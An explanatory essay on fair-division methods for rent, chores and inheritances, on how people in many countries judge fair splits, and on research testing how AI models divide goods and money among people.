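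Gal and colleagues also showed 46 Spliddit users two solutions to their own rent problem, with the other tenants' figures slightly altered for privacy. On a five-point scale, the users rated their own outcome 4.27 on average under the new method and 3.19 under an arbitrary envy-free solution. Their average ratings of the other tenants' outcome were 4.15 and 2.82, respectively.

Priya can save money by lying. If she knows Tom's values and says the large room is worth only $1,010 to her, her rent falls to $1,005. If she says less than $1,000, she loses the room. No envy-free method can rule out gains from lying, but Gal and colleagues thought strategic behaviour mattered little in practice, because Spliddit's users entered their values separately and mostly didn't know how the algorithm worked. Their argument may be weaker now that anyone can ask an assistant to explain the algorithm.

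The method also assumes that people can pay what they say a room is worth. If Priya can't spend more than $980 on the large room, Tom will envy her at any rent she can afford. *Fair Rent Division* (Gangam, Taherijam and Vazirani, 2025) gives algorithms that account for budgets and either find an envy-free solution or show that none exists.

### Dividing the chores

With chores, the points measure burden, so people want fewer of them. A fair share is now at most 1/n of the total burden. Dana and Eli live together and rate four chores:

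| | Cooking | Laundry | Bathroom | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Eli | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

Here are four ways to divide them:

| Dana does | Eli does | Dana's burden | Eli's burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, bathroom | Laundry, shopping | 70 | 60 |
| Laundry, bathroom | Cooking, shopping | 40 | 40 |
| Laundry, shopping | Cooking, bathroom | 30 | 40 |
| Laundry, shopping, one bathroom clean in five | Cooking, four bathroom cleans in five | 36 | 36 |

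In the first row, each person has two chores, and both would gladly swap. The second is envy-free and equitable. The third is less equal, but it reduces Dana's burden by ten points without adding to Eli's, so the second isn't Pareto optimal. Eli could still object to the third because he has to live with Dana and would notice that she had the better deal.

The last row applies the idea behind adjusted winner. Dana takes back a small share of the bathroom chore, and both people are better off than at 40 each. Splitting a chore this way only works if people can take turns doing it. Dana would still prefer the third row.

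*Kajibuntan* (Igarashi and Yokoyama, 2023) describes a Japanese app that helps couples divide chores without rating them in points, which few couples would do. Couples pick from a list of 52 chores and say who does each one now. They also enter how long each chore takes them and whether they like it, dislike it or feel neutral. The app multiplies the minutes by one for a chore they like, two for a neutral one and three for one they dislike, so half an hour of ironing counts as 30 for someone who enjoys it and 90 for someone who dislikes it. Each person then sees a pie chart of their current share of the burden. The app suggests either moving a single chore or adopting a new division that is Pareto optimal and envy-free up to one chore, which the couple can edit.

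Eli would gain nothing by clicking "dislike" for everything, because the app compares each person's burden with their own total. He would have to exaggerate only about the chores he wants to avoid. The multipliers are also guesses, and someone who irons slowly, or claims to, is likely to get less ironing.

Almost 13,000 people visited the site, and about 60% of the 131 who answered a questionnaire said it helped them discuss their chores. Igarashi and Yokoyama warn that some chores go together, such as cooking and buying groceries. If Eli cooks, he may want to do the shopping too, which is a reason to prefer the second row of the table.

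### What people think of these tests

People who can compare their gains often care more about equality than about envy-freeness, a central test in fair-division theory. Herreiner and Puppe had 204 participants bargain in pairs or threes over objects that were worth different amounts to each of them. In one round, a pair could choose a division worth 46 to one player and 47 to the other, but the first player valued the second's objects at 60. An envy-free division was worth 55 to the first and 38 to the second. Over three rounds of this type, 62 of the 70 pairs who reached an agreement chose the nearly equal division, and 4 chose the envy-free one. When the nearly equal division was also envy-free, 66 of 70 pairs chose it.

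However, participants knew they would exchange the objects for cash, which made it natural to compare totals. Grace and Hugo have no such common unit for comparing a piano and a watch.

*Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2007) describes how bargainers seem to reach a decision. They start from the most equal division, then accept a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, provided it doesn't create too much inequality. Dana and Eli would start at 40 each and move to 30 and 40, unless a gap of ten seemed too large.

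Hosseini and colleagues asked 150 people to imagine being one of four pirates who had divided ten pieces of treasure. When participants saw only their own bundle, they accepted 85% of bundles that were a fair share and 78% of those one item short of it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Overall, they approved of envy-free divisions most often.

The wording of the question made a large difference. Some participants said whether their bundle was acceptable, and others said whether they wanted to keep it or swap with another pirate. In Han and colleagues' analysis of the same data, people judged 73% of bundles fair when asked about acceptability and 31% when asked about swapping. (Most AI models were stricter than people.) If an assistant asks Hugo "Is this acceptable?", he may say yes even if he would rather have Grace's pile.

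In a scenario about imaginary pirates, participants who could improve their own bundle at another pirate's expense did so 85% of the time when they knew only their own values, and 72% of the time when they could see what the other pirate would lose. Real heirs might behave differently, since the pirates were imaginary and every participant was paid one dollar whatever they chose.

Hosseini and colleagues also cite a study in which people thought that divisions they had discussed were fairer than ones Spliddit had calculated. In another study, letting people change a calculated division made it seem fairer, but explaining it did not. These findings are a reason for an assistant to offer a division as a draft that the parties can change.

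### Housework in practice

Most couples don't divide their chores this deliberately. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average hours per day spent in selected household activities*, American women averaged 2.38 hours a day on household activities in 2025 and men 1.58. Women spent about 16 minutes a day on laundry and men 4, while men spent twice as long as women on the lawn and garden. These averages include people who live alone, so they don't show how couples divide the work. The Bureau's *American Time Use Survey Summary* (2026) reports that, among adults living with children under 6, women spent 2.8 hours a day on childcare as their main activity and men 1.7. A government shutdown interrupted the survey for six weeks in autumn 2025, which may have affected the results slightly.

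Paid work accounts for some of the gap. Ervin, Churchill and colleagues, in *Unpaid labour and mental health*, used surveys from 2005 to 2022 of 8,734 Australians who lived with a partner and children under 15. Women did 25 hours of housework a week and men 11, but men did 41 hours of paid work and women 20. Counting all paid and unpaid work, women did 78 hours and men 71.

In the same surveys, 63% of women said they did more than their fair share of the housework, yet 71% were satisfied with how they and their partner divided it, so at least a third of women were satisfied with a division they considered unfair to them. Ervin and colleagues suggest that judgements of fairness draw on social norms and comparisons with a partner, while satisfaction depends more on what a person wants and expects. Both men and women had poorer mental health when they thought they did either more or less than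 their fair share, even after adjusting for hours of housework, childcare and paid work. Equal hours may therefore not be enough to make a division feel fair.

The study doesn't show what causes people to call a division fair. One obstacle is that partners may disagree about who does what. The University of Queensland's *How everyday household tasks impact relationships* describes a study of 235 heterosexual couples, in which women reported doing almost 25% more of the planning and scheduling than their partners said they did. The more a couple disagreed about how they shared the work, the worse their relationship tended to be. People may overestimate how much they do, but planning is also hard for others to see.

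A list of chores can easily leave out planning, such as noticing that the soap has run out, remembering a dentist's appointment or arranging for a cleaner. *Successful career women still shoulder the majority of the mental load* (University of Bath, 2025) reports a survey of 2,133 American parents in which mothers were responsible for an average of 13.72 of these mental tasks and fathers for 8.2. Mothers who earned more than $100,000 did 17% less housework than other mothers, but no less planning.

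Some methods count planning a task separately from carrying it out. USC Public Exchange (2024) describes one called Fair Play, a set of 100 household task cards that covers both. USC Dornsife researchers used this distinction in a survey of 322 mothers about 30 tasks and found that couples shared the planning even less equally than the physical work. Mothers with a larger share of the planning also reported more depression, stress and burnout, though the survey can't show which caused which.

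Leaving out planning can reverse the result of a calculation. Suppose Dana also plans the meals, writes the shopping lists and calls the plumber, and finds this work as much of a burden as the shopping. In the third row of the table, her burden rises from 30 to 50 while Eli's stays at 40, so the division that seemed to favour her gives her the larger burden. An assistant could catch this by asking Dana and Eli, separately if possible, what each of them has to remember as well as what they do.

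## Which divisions people judge fair, and how far they disagree

If an assistant doesn't know which basis of division two flatmates would prefer, it could fall back on the one most people consider fair. People asked about their own rent or chores tend to favour the basis that suits them, so economists often ask impartial spectators instead, as Konow did in the experiment with the letters.

### Impartial spectators

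In a typical experiment, two strangers do the same small job online. One gets $6 and the other gets nothing. A third person, the spectator, can leave the money where it is or move some of it to the worker with nothing, and the experimenters then pay the workers accordingly. They tell some spectators that a lottery decided who got the money, and tell others that it went to the more productive worker. The experimenters assign these explanations at random, so any average difference between the two groups' choices must come from the explanation.

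Researchers use these choices to define three fairness views. An egalitarian shares the money equally in both cases. A meritocrat shares it equally after a lottery but leaves the more productive worker ahead. A libertarian leaves both the lottery winner and the more productive worker ahead. *Merit or luck?* (Mercer, 2026) points out that these labels describe choices in an experiment, not complete political identities, so someone classed as a libertarian here may well vote for high taxes.

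Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) also write the three views as formulas in *Attitudes to inequality*. Suppose Rosa packs 12 boxes and Theo packs 8, but the experimenter happens to pay 25 cents for each of her boxes and 75 cents for each of his. Rosa brings in $3 and Theo $6, so they have $9 to divide.

| Fairness view | Rule | Rosa gets | Theo gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Half each | $4.50 | $4.50 |
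| Meritocratic | In proportion to boxes packed | $5.40 | $3.60 |
| Libertarian | In proportion to money brought in | $3.00 | $6.00 |

If the rates had been the same, the meritocratic and libertarian rules would have produced the same division. If Rosa and Theo had also packed the same number of boxes, all three rules would have given them half each.

When each spectator makes only one decision, researchers cannot tell whether a person who leaves the better worker ahead is a meritocrat or a libertarian, so they have to compare groups. If 40 out of 100 spectators leave a lottery winner ahead, and 75 out of another 100 leave the more productive worker ahead, the estimate is 40% libertarian, 25% egalitarian and 35% meritocratic (the difference between 75 and 40). This assumes that anyone who would reward luck would also reward performance.

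### Sixty countries

In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 65,000 people in 60 countries to make this decision. These spectators could leave one worker with $6 and the other with $0, change the split to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3. *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026, but the fieldwork dates from 2018.

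The study measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which for two people is the gap between their amounts divided by the total. The three options therefore score 1, 0.5 and 0. Rutar (2026), in *The world's inequality paradox*, reports that spectators chose an average Gini of 0.366 when a lottery had picked the winner and 0.678, or 85% higher, when performance had. On average, they left a lottery winner with about $4.10 and the more productive worker with about $5.03.

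For a third group, a lottery again picked the winner, but half of any money the spectator took away was lost. Equalising left each worker with $2 and destroyed the other $2. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, the average Gini rose only to 0.417, or by 14%. So whether the winner had earned the money mattered about six times as much to spectators as whether sharing it would be wasteful. But the experiment tested only one rate of waste, and people may care more about waste when the lost money is their own.

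Worldwide, Rutar reports, 37% of people were meritocrats, 37% were libertarians and 27% were egalitarians (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). These averages hide large differences between countries:

| Largest meritocratic shares | Largest libertarian shares |
|---|---|
| Canada, 70% | China, 71% |
| Australia, 68% | Vietnam, 64% |
| Italy, 65% | Uganda, 63% |

Norwegians were the least willing to accept inequality caused by luck. But Bertil Tungodden, one of the economists who ran the study, rejects the common view that Norway is egalitarian and calls it "a meritocratic country" in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* As an example, he says that few sports fans complain about what star athletes earn.

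Richer countries tend to have a larger share of meritocrats, and the correlation between that share and the logarithm of income per person is about 0.62. Almås and her colleagues can't say why. Living under institutions that reward performance may lead people to think such rewards are fair, or people who already think so may build such institutions.

No view has a worldwide majority, but most people agree on the answer in each of the two simple cases. Nearly three-quarters of people are meritocrats or libertarians, who would let the more productive worker end up with more. Nearly two-thirds are meritocrats or egalitarians, who would share a lottery prize equally. An assistant that rewarded performance and evened out luck would therefore agree with most people in both cases. In China, it would agree with most people about performance but not about luck.

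### Differences within a country

In an earlier experiment, published in 2020, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians, whatever its source. Both groups accepted more inequality when the winner had earned the money, with the Gini coefficient rising by about 0.20 in the United States and 0.15 in Norway. Making redistribution costly had little or no effect in either country.

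The United States and Norway had similar proportions of meritocrats. The main difference was that more Americans were libertarians and more Norwegians were egalitarians. Being American is therefore weak evidence that a user wants to reward merit, and slightly better evidence that they would let a lucky winner keep the money.

Occupation may matter as much as nationality. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) describes an experiment with MBA students as the spectators. In the latest version of the results, they chose an average Gini of 0.43 when earnings depended on luck and 0.61 when they depended on performance, compared with 0.29 and 0.57 in four representative American samples. The students also cared much more about waste, and chose a Gini 0.21 higher when redistribution had a cost. A manager with an MBA could easily disagree with staff about how to divide their bonus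 fairly, even if they all grew up in the same country.

People's views also change over their lives. Almås and colleagues' 2022 review describes a study of Norwegian schoolchildren in which most fifth-graders were egalitarian, but the most common view from seventh grade onwards was meritocratic. In another experiment from the review, people who had just lost a tournament gave more to others who had lost one.

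The three categories are also rather crude. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, found that most people hold intermediate positions rather than strictly egalitarian or libertarian ones. For example, someone might think a lottery winner should keep $4 out of $6, but the spectators in the 60-country study could not choose that split.

### Leaving the money alone

A spectator who does nothing after a lottery counts as a libertarian, but people may do nothing for other reasons, such as feeling that it isn't their place to take money from a stranger. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024) suggest that this could explain the Chinese results. They ran a similar experiment with students at elite universities in China and France, and varied how much each worker had at the start. The Chinese students were more likely than the French students to leave the money alone, whatever the starting amounts.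 Once Belguise and colleagues excluded people who did this, the remaining Chinese students did distinguish between merit and luck.

This evidence isn't decisive, because excluding everyone who leaves the money alone regardless of the starting amounts removes convinced libertarians as well as people who are merely reluctant to move it. But survey evidence supports the same conclusion. *Inequality acceptance in China* (Urban, 2025) reports on a study in which people in China considered hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck, and held views on fairness similar to those of Americans.

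Having spectators divide the money from scratch might be a better test, because they couldn't avoid making a choice. An assistant could likewise ask Theo how he would divide the money before it proposes a split.

### When nobody knows who earned it

Spectators in these experiments know exactly why one worker got the money, but an assistant usually has to guess, as do most people who argue about pay. *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?* (Folkestad, 2026) summarises an article by Cappelen and Tungodden, who point out that people can agree that effort and achievement should be rewarded and still disagree about how much inequality to accept. Some of them think income gaps mostly reflect effort and talent, while others put more weight on social background and luck.

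Judging how much luck contributed to an outcome is especially hard when people had unequal opportunities. *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (2022) contrasts this with the coin flips used in many experiments, where luck is easy to see and unrelated to performance. If someone with a head start wins, both luck and ability may have contributed. In the paper's model of a winner-take-all contest, how a spectator should divide the winnings depends on how much they think the better performer ought to get and how likely it is that the better performer lost.

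Suppose Rosa and Theo now work in sales, and whoever brings in more revenue wins a $6,000 bonus. Rosa has a richer territory, so the same performance brings in twice as much revenue for her as for Theo. Assume that each person's performance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 and doesn't depend on the other's. If Rosa wins, how likely is it that she was the better seller?

1. Rosa is the better seller half the time, and when she is, she always wins.
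2. Theo wins only if his performance is more than twice as good as hers, which happens a quarter of the time.
3. Rosa therefore wins three-quarters of the time, and she is the better seller in two-thirds of those cases (½ ÷ ¾).

If Theo had won, we could be certain that he was the better seller. Rosa's win is much weaker evidence.

Suppose a meritocrat thinks the better seller should get the whole $6,000. One reasonable compromise is to divide the money according to each person's probability of being the better seller, which gives Rosa $4,000 and Theo $2,000. This is the best choice for someone who thinks that doubling an error makes it four times as bad. But someone who thinks an error's badness is proportional to its size should give Rosa everything, since she is more likely than not to deserve it. So people who agree on both the ideal and the odds can still choose different divisions if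 some of them worry more about large errors.

People can also misjudge the odds. A meritocrat who ignores the sales figures will think the two sellers are equally likely to be the better one, and may give them $3,000 each. Another who forgets about the territories will take Rosa's win as proof that she is better and leave her the $6,000. They share a fairness view and have the same information, but an observer would probably take the first for an egalitarian and the second for a libertarian.

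People's own interests may affect these judgements too. In their review, Almås and colleagues find the evidence consistent with a self-serving bias in what people believe about the sources of inequality. Rosa will probably find it easier than Theo to believe that her territory made little difference. If both think the better seller deserves the bonus, debating that principle won't help them, but checking last year's revenue for each territory might. An assistant should therefore find out whether the parties disagree about what is fair or about what happened.

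### Small sums and strangers

Hufe and Weishaar found that high stakes did not significantly change the fairness views they measured, which addresses the concern that people in these experiments may take less care over $6 than over an inheritance. They also concluded that hypothetical questions about realistic situations can be informative. This is useful because experiments with real inheritances would be too expensive to run.

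A bigger problem is that the workers are strangers. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) surveyed 64,000 people in 60 countries about how their altruism depends on their relationship to the recipient. How much the relationship matters varies systematically with age and religiosity, and between societies. These findings are about generosity, but people might also use a different rule to divide resources among people they know.

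The psychologist Morton Deutsch proposed in 1975 that how a group divides resources depends on its main aim. In his view, members tend to divide by contribution if the aim is to produce something, equally if it is to get on well together, and by need if it is to look after one another.

The anthropologist Alan Fiske later distinguished four kinds of relationship, and people would handle a restaurant bill differently in each. In communal sharing, whoever has money pays and nobody keeps track. In authority ranking, status matters, so people might expect the boss to pay for everyone. In equality matching, people pay the same amount or take turns. In market pricing, each person pays for what they ate.

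The surveys in earlier sections fit this pattern, since people favoured dividing company profits by contribution, while flatmates mostly split bills equally. But sharing a bill is not the same as sharing a profit, so the relationship between the people may not explain the difference. Deutsch's account also does not easily explain Kittel and colleagues' laboratory groups, which met most of their members' needs even though the members had no close ties.

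People's judgements also depend on what they think is appropriate for a particular kind of recipient, such as children. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to share a reward between two children who had completed the same task. Norwegians were far more likely to equalise the amounts. A couple from different countries might therefore disagree about whether one of their children can keep a prize, even if they never argue about their own money.

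Two people can also have more than one kind of relationship. Suppose two sisters run a bakery, and one of them works fewer hours after having a baby. As business partners, they might divide the profits by hours worked, but as sisters, they might divide them equally or give more to the one with the baby. An assistant can't tell which rule they want just from knowing that they are sisters, but it could ask how they have divided the profits until now and whether they ever discussed what would happen if one of them had to work less.

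### From popular opinion to a default

With these limits in mind, consider an argument for following the majority:

1. Most people think that a certain split is fair in cases like this one.
2. The assistant has no better evidence about what these particular people think.
3. So it should assume that they want that split.

The main strength of this argument is that, if the assistant must treat everyone alike, it will be wrong about as few people as possible. That is a reasonable aim for small sums. But even when a large majority shares a view, many groups can still be divided. In Canada, where 70% of people are meritocrats, two people picked at random would both be meritocrats 49% of the time, and three would all be meritocrats 34% of the time. Based on the worldwide shares, two people picked at random would have the same fairness view only about a third of the time. Friends and couples probably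 agree more often than that, but these studies didn't measure how much more often.

The disagreement matters because a division can fail if some of the parties think it is unfair. In a 2026 article on fairness outside the laboratory, Fehr and Wu note that concerns about fairness can affect a whole group even when only some of its members have them. For example, workers may put in less effort after a pay cut they consider unfair. Similarly, a split that pleases two of three flatmates can fail if the third stops cleaning the kitchen.

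The second premise is also doubtful, because the assistant can often get better evidence by asking. And the argument concerns only what people want, so it can't show that a split is right. Majorities have thought it fair to leave daughters out of wills. An assistant that repeats the most common opinion to millions of users could make such an opinion harder to change.

Survey results can still help an assistant decide what to ask about. It can first check whether the three fairness views would lead to different splits. If Rosa and Theo packed the same number of boxes at the same rate, each gets half under every view, so asking about fairness would waste their time. If only the rates differed, an egalitarian and a meritocrat would still give them half each, but a libertarian would not. The assistant then has a reason to ask whether Rosa and Theo agreed to the rates in advance, since that could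 matter to people who would otherwise attribute the difference to luck.

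## Which divisions AI models choose

When a request doesn't say how to divide something, an assistant may pick a basis that most people would not. Researchers have tested this by giving AI models the kinds of problems that economists give to people. Some researchers conclude that models neglect equality, while others conclude that models favour it.

### Dividing things among other people

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B ten problems from a questionnaire that Herreiner and Puppe had given to people in 2007. Each problem lists a few people, three to six objects and the value each person places on each object. The models had to find the fairest division, and each model answered every problem 100 times.

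One of the problems also includes 5 units of money. With names added, it looks like this:

| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Luis | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Maya | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Here are three ways to divide everything, with the value of each person's bundle to them:

| Division | Kim | Luis | Maya | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 to Kim, 2 and the money to Luis, 3 to Maya | 45 | 45 | 45 | 135 |
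| Object 1 to Kim, 2 to Luis, 3 and the money to Maya | 45 | 40 | 50 | 135 |
| The money to Kim, object 2 to Luis, 1 and 3 to Maya | 5 | 40 | 95 | 140 |

The first division is equitable, although Maya would rather have Kim's object. The second is envy-free. The third has the highest possible total value because it gives each object to whoever values it most, but it leaves Kim with almost nothing.

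Of the people who answered the questionnaire, 55.1% chose the first division and 12.7% the second. GPT-4o chose the first in 8% of its responses and Gemini in 2%, while Claude and Llama never did. Only Gemini chose the second, in 4% of its responses.

The contrast was sharper in a problem without money, where exactly one division gave everyone the same value. People chose that division most often, in 32.6% of responses. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. Hosseini and Khanna then made every alternative in two of the problems much more unequal, but the models still did not choose the equitable division.

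One could defend GPT-4o's choices on the grounds that the equitable division was usually wasteful. In all but one of the ten problems, another division would have made somebody better off and nobody worse off.

The models did not avoid waste consistently, which weakens that defence. In two problems they, like people, often threw away an object that nobody valued much, because giving it to anyone would have caused envy. Claude tended to give each person one favourite object and discard the rest. The models also misused definitions and compared numbers wrongly. Their answers could change when the same people or objects appeared in a different order, which makes it hard to attribute a view of fairness to them.

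### Writing a division and picking one

Hosseini and Khanna also let the models choose from a list of four or five divisions, taken mostly from people's most popular answers. In each of the five problems they tried, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equitable division more than 60% of the time. Claude did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. In the problem where GPT-4o had written the equitable division only once in 100 attempts, it picked that division from the list in more than 80% of responses.

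The likely reason is that equitable divisions are hard to find. The models' explanations show that they often handed out objects one at a time to people who valued them highly. This can produce a high total value, and sometimes an envy-free division, but it rarely gives everyone equal value. To do that, a model has to compare whole divisions, which is much easier when it is given a list of them.

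So GPT-4o and Claude probably seemed indifferent to inequality partly because they failed to find the equitable division. An assistant that drafts several divisions before recommending one could therefore give a different answer from one that recommends the first it finds. Failure to search doesn't explain the choices of Gemini and Llama. Even when they were shown the equitable division, Gemini picked it less than 2% of the time and Llama less than 1%. Gemini most often picked the division with the highest total.

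### Total benefit before equal benefit

Cookson, Ebadian and Shah ran a much larger test in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (2026). They generated tens of thousands of random problems, typically with five people and 15 objects, and told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide the objects "fairly". They scored the divisions for total value and envy.

Suppose Kim and Luis divide four identical chairs, each worth 20 to Kim and 10 to Luis.

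| Chairs for Kim and Luis | Total value | Share of highest possible total | Envy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 and 1 | 70 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 2 and 2 | 60 | 75% | 100% |

The envy score is the value that the person with the strongest complaint places on their own bundle, as a percentage of what the other person's bundle minus one item would be worth to them. In the second row, Luis has one chair worth 10. If we remove one of Kim's three chairs, the other two would be worth 20 to him, so the score is 50%. A score of 100% means that the division is envy-free up to one item.

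On average, the models reached 92% to 94% of the highest possible total value. Their envy scores were only 35% for GPT-4o, 36% for Claude and 17% for Gemini. Spliddit's algorithm for dividing belongings, which maximises the product of everyone's values, scored 86% for total value and 100% for envy. (For the chairs, the three products are 0, 600 and 800, so the algorithm would give Kim and Luis two each.) The models therefore gained a little total value by leaving somebody with a much worse deal.

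Two features of the test may exaggerate the problem. First, some people in the random problems valued almost everything more highly than others did, as Kim does with the chairs, so maximising the total favours them. As these differences grew, the models' envy scores fell rapidly while their totals stayed high. Second, the problems were random. Cookson and colleagues also tried 4,835 real cases from Spliddit, where everyone has 1,000 points to assign, and the models did much better on envy. They did better even than on random problems in which everyone had the same number of points.

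Second, the prompt told the models to return only a list of who gets what, with no reasoning. Giving each object to whoever values it most is an easy shortcut under those conditions, but the models didn't always take it. When there were as many objects as people, they were more likely to give everyone one object, even if this reduced the total value.

The models behaved much the same when dividing heirlooms among siblings after a parent's death as when dividing machines among teams in a company. Cookson and colleagues described each situation in only one line, so a fuller account of the family might have had a larger effect.

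A different kind of test also found that models put output ahead of equality. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign maths and research questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller AI models of varying ability. They treated each question as a job opportunity and measured how evenly the questions were shared, on a scale where 1 is perfect equality. The 20 models scored between 0.415 (GPT-5-High) and 0.637 (Kimi-K2), whereas assigning the questions at random scored 0.817. Always giving the next question to the smaller model that had received the fewest beat all 20 models on a combined score for equality and output.

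Shi and colleagues chose to treat the questions as benefits, but a model could easily have read them as work that somebody has to do. In that case, giving most of them to whoever does them best is reasonable. But the amount of reasoning affected the results here too. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to a one-sentence explanation, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45.

### Equal treatment, need and blame

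The people in these problems differ only in their tastes or abilities. Other researchers have given models reasons to treat people differently, such as a disadvantage or an urgent need.

*EVENS* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognise two kinds of treatment as fair. If one of two job applicants is disabled, equal treatment ignores the disability, while compensating treatment gives the disabled applicant extra help. Legal experts identified 11 characteristics that anti-discrimination laws protect, and found 33 real situations involving them in court cases and news reports. Chen and colleagues used these situations to write 333 questions about whether a given treatment was fair.

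GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Kimi were significantly more likely to call equal treatment fair than compensating treatment. A fourth model, ChatGLM, showed no significant difference, but it also tended to call biased treatment fair, so it may have been answering yes to most questions.

These answers don't show how the models would divide resources. Compensating treatment is also legally and politically disputed, especially when it depends on race or gender. A model that doesn't readily call it fair in hiring may still give a larger bedroom to a flatmate in a wheelchair.

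*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) provides better evidence, because the models had to hand out money and several were newer. Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, divided $10,000 among two, four or five people who had asked for help with rent, medical costs or education. The median model split the money equally in every case where the requests differed only in names that suggested race or gender, but in 3% of cases where they differed only in how the person had come to need help.

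In one set of requests, everyone was behind on their rent. One person had lost their job after months of weak sales, another had quit in the hope of finding something better, and a third had lost their job after missing shifts because of drinking. A fourth had the same drinking problem but had started treatment and been sober for over 30 days. Across all the requests, the average differences were:

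- $469 more for people whose problems had an outside cause than for those whose own choices had caused them
- $691 more for people who had made such a choice than for those with a stigmatised problem such as drinking
- $795 more for people with a stigmatised problem who were trying to overcome it than for those who weren't.

With five requests, an equal share would be $2,000, so these differences are large. In Bauer and colleagues' firewood experiment, people similarly gave a sick neighbour less wood if smoking had caused the illness. But Lukk did not ask people to divide the $10,000, so we can't tell whether models are harsher or more forgiving than people. Lukk is also very concerned about models punishing people for stigmatised needs, however common such judgements are.

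The models may have split the money equally because they saw no relevant difference between the people, following something like the presumption of equality, or because they recognised a standard test for bias. When Lukk gave people of different races different stories as well as different names, the median model split the money equally in only 2% of cases. This would be expected if the models thought that some stories described greater need, but it also means that they rarely split equally when they have other information about the people.

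In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, 208 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible options. When one option promoted justice, the models chose it 57% to 70% of the time, more often than they chose options promoting any other value. Most of these choices fell into a category the researchers call "equality", a word that can be misleading in medical dilemmas. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models pay too little attention to need.

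However, "equality" here refers to whether a very expensive treatment, costing perhaps $2 million a year, takes up too much of a limited health budget. A model could refuse to fund it because the money would do more good elsewhere, which is an argument about total benefit. None of these cases involved a choice between equal and unequal shares.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the models' choices depended on who was deciding. For the GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that respected a patient's wishes were 5.7 times higher when an individual was deciding than when a committee was. The cases differed in other ways too, so the decision-maker may not explain the whole gap. But an assistant could plausibly suggest one way of sharing a bonus to a manager and another to a staff committee.

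### Judging their own share

In most of the tests so far, the models had nothing to gain. When Hosseini and Khanna made a model one of the recipients, it sometimes favoured itself and sometimes gave up value to benefit others. Han and colleagues told each model to imagine being one of the pirates with a share of the treasure. They asked it the same questions that the 150 people in the original experiment answered, in the same order, and collected about 1,500 answers per model.

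Phi-4, one of the smallest models, matched individual people's answers most often (67% of the time), and DeepSeek-R1 matched them least often (55%). GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model, matched 61%. No model could have matched every answer, because people sometimes answered the same question differently. The models matched people most often on very small and very large bundles, where people also agreed with each other most.

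Most models were stricter than people. When the pirates could see only their own bundle, people accepted 80% of bundles worth a fair share or somewhat less, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33%. When the pirates could also see what the others had received, people accepted 86% of these bundles and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19%. The main exception was envy-free divisions, which most models accepted more often than people did.

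Han and colleagues point out that high standards in an assistant can be a disadvantage when no division of whole objects is perfectly fair. If Hugo lets an assistant negotiate with Grace over their father's belongings, it might reject an offer he would have happily accepted, and he could end up with a worse one or a longer argument.

The models also changed their criterion depending on the question. Han and colleagues used another AI model to classify the reasoning of three models, and found the following patterns:

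| What the pirate sees and has to decide | Most common criterion |
|---|---|
| Own bundle only: is it acceptable? | Whether it is worth a quarter of the treasure (75–100% of responses) |
| All bundles and the others' valuations: is it acceptable? | Whether it is envy-free (56–95%) |
| All bundles: keep this one or swap? | How much the pirate would gain (65–97%, except when the division was envy-free) |

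Replacing the pirates with siblings, competitors or refugees mostly made little difference. An assistant that considers whether Hugo should accept an offer may therefore apply a different standard from one that considers whether he would rather swap, even though the family and furniture are the same.

When they could see how a swap would affect the other pirate, all the models took more than 80% of the swaps that would benefit both sides, while people took fewer than half. But most models never made a swap that helped the other pirate at their own expense, though a substantial fraction of people did.

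Models can be much more generous in other games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. BFI's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), a research brief from the University of Chicago, reports that some models behave much like people, but others offer considerably more than half. The risk of refusal gives a proposer a selfish reason to make a decent offer, but it doesn't explain why a model would offer so much more than an equal share, or why generosity that appears in one game is missing from another.

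### How models can neglect equality and favour it

To see how these findings relate, suppose a model had proposed Grace and Hugo's original division, in which she takes the piano and the car and he takes the painting and the watch.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Do both value their own things equally? | No: 75 points for Grace and 60 for Hugo |
| Is the total value as high as possible? | Yes: 135 |
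| Would either prefer the other's things? | No |
| Do both get the same number of things? | Yes: two each |

Hosseini and Khanna would say the model passed over a more equitable division, in which Grace takes the piano and the watch (55) and Hugo takes the car and the painting (50). It would get full marks on both of Cookson and colleagues' scores. Han and colleagues' strictest models would probably accept either bundle, because the division is envy-free. Someone interested in equal treatment might be satisfied because Grace and Hugo each had 100 points to spend under the same rule.

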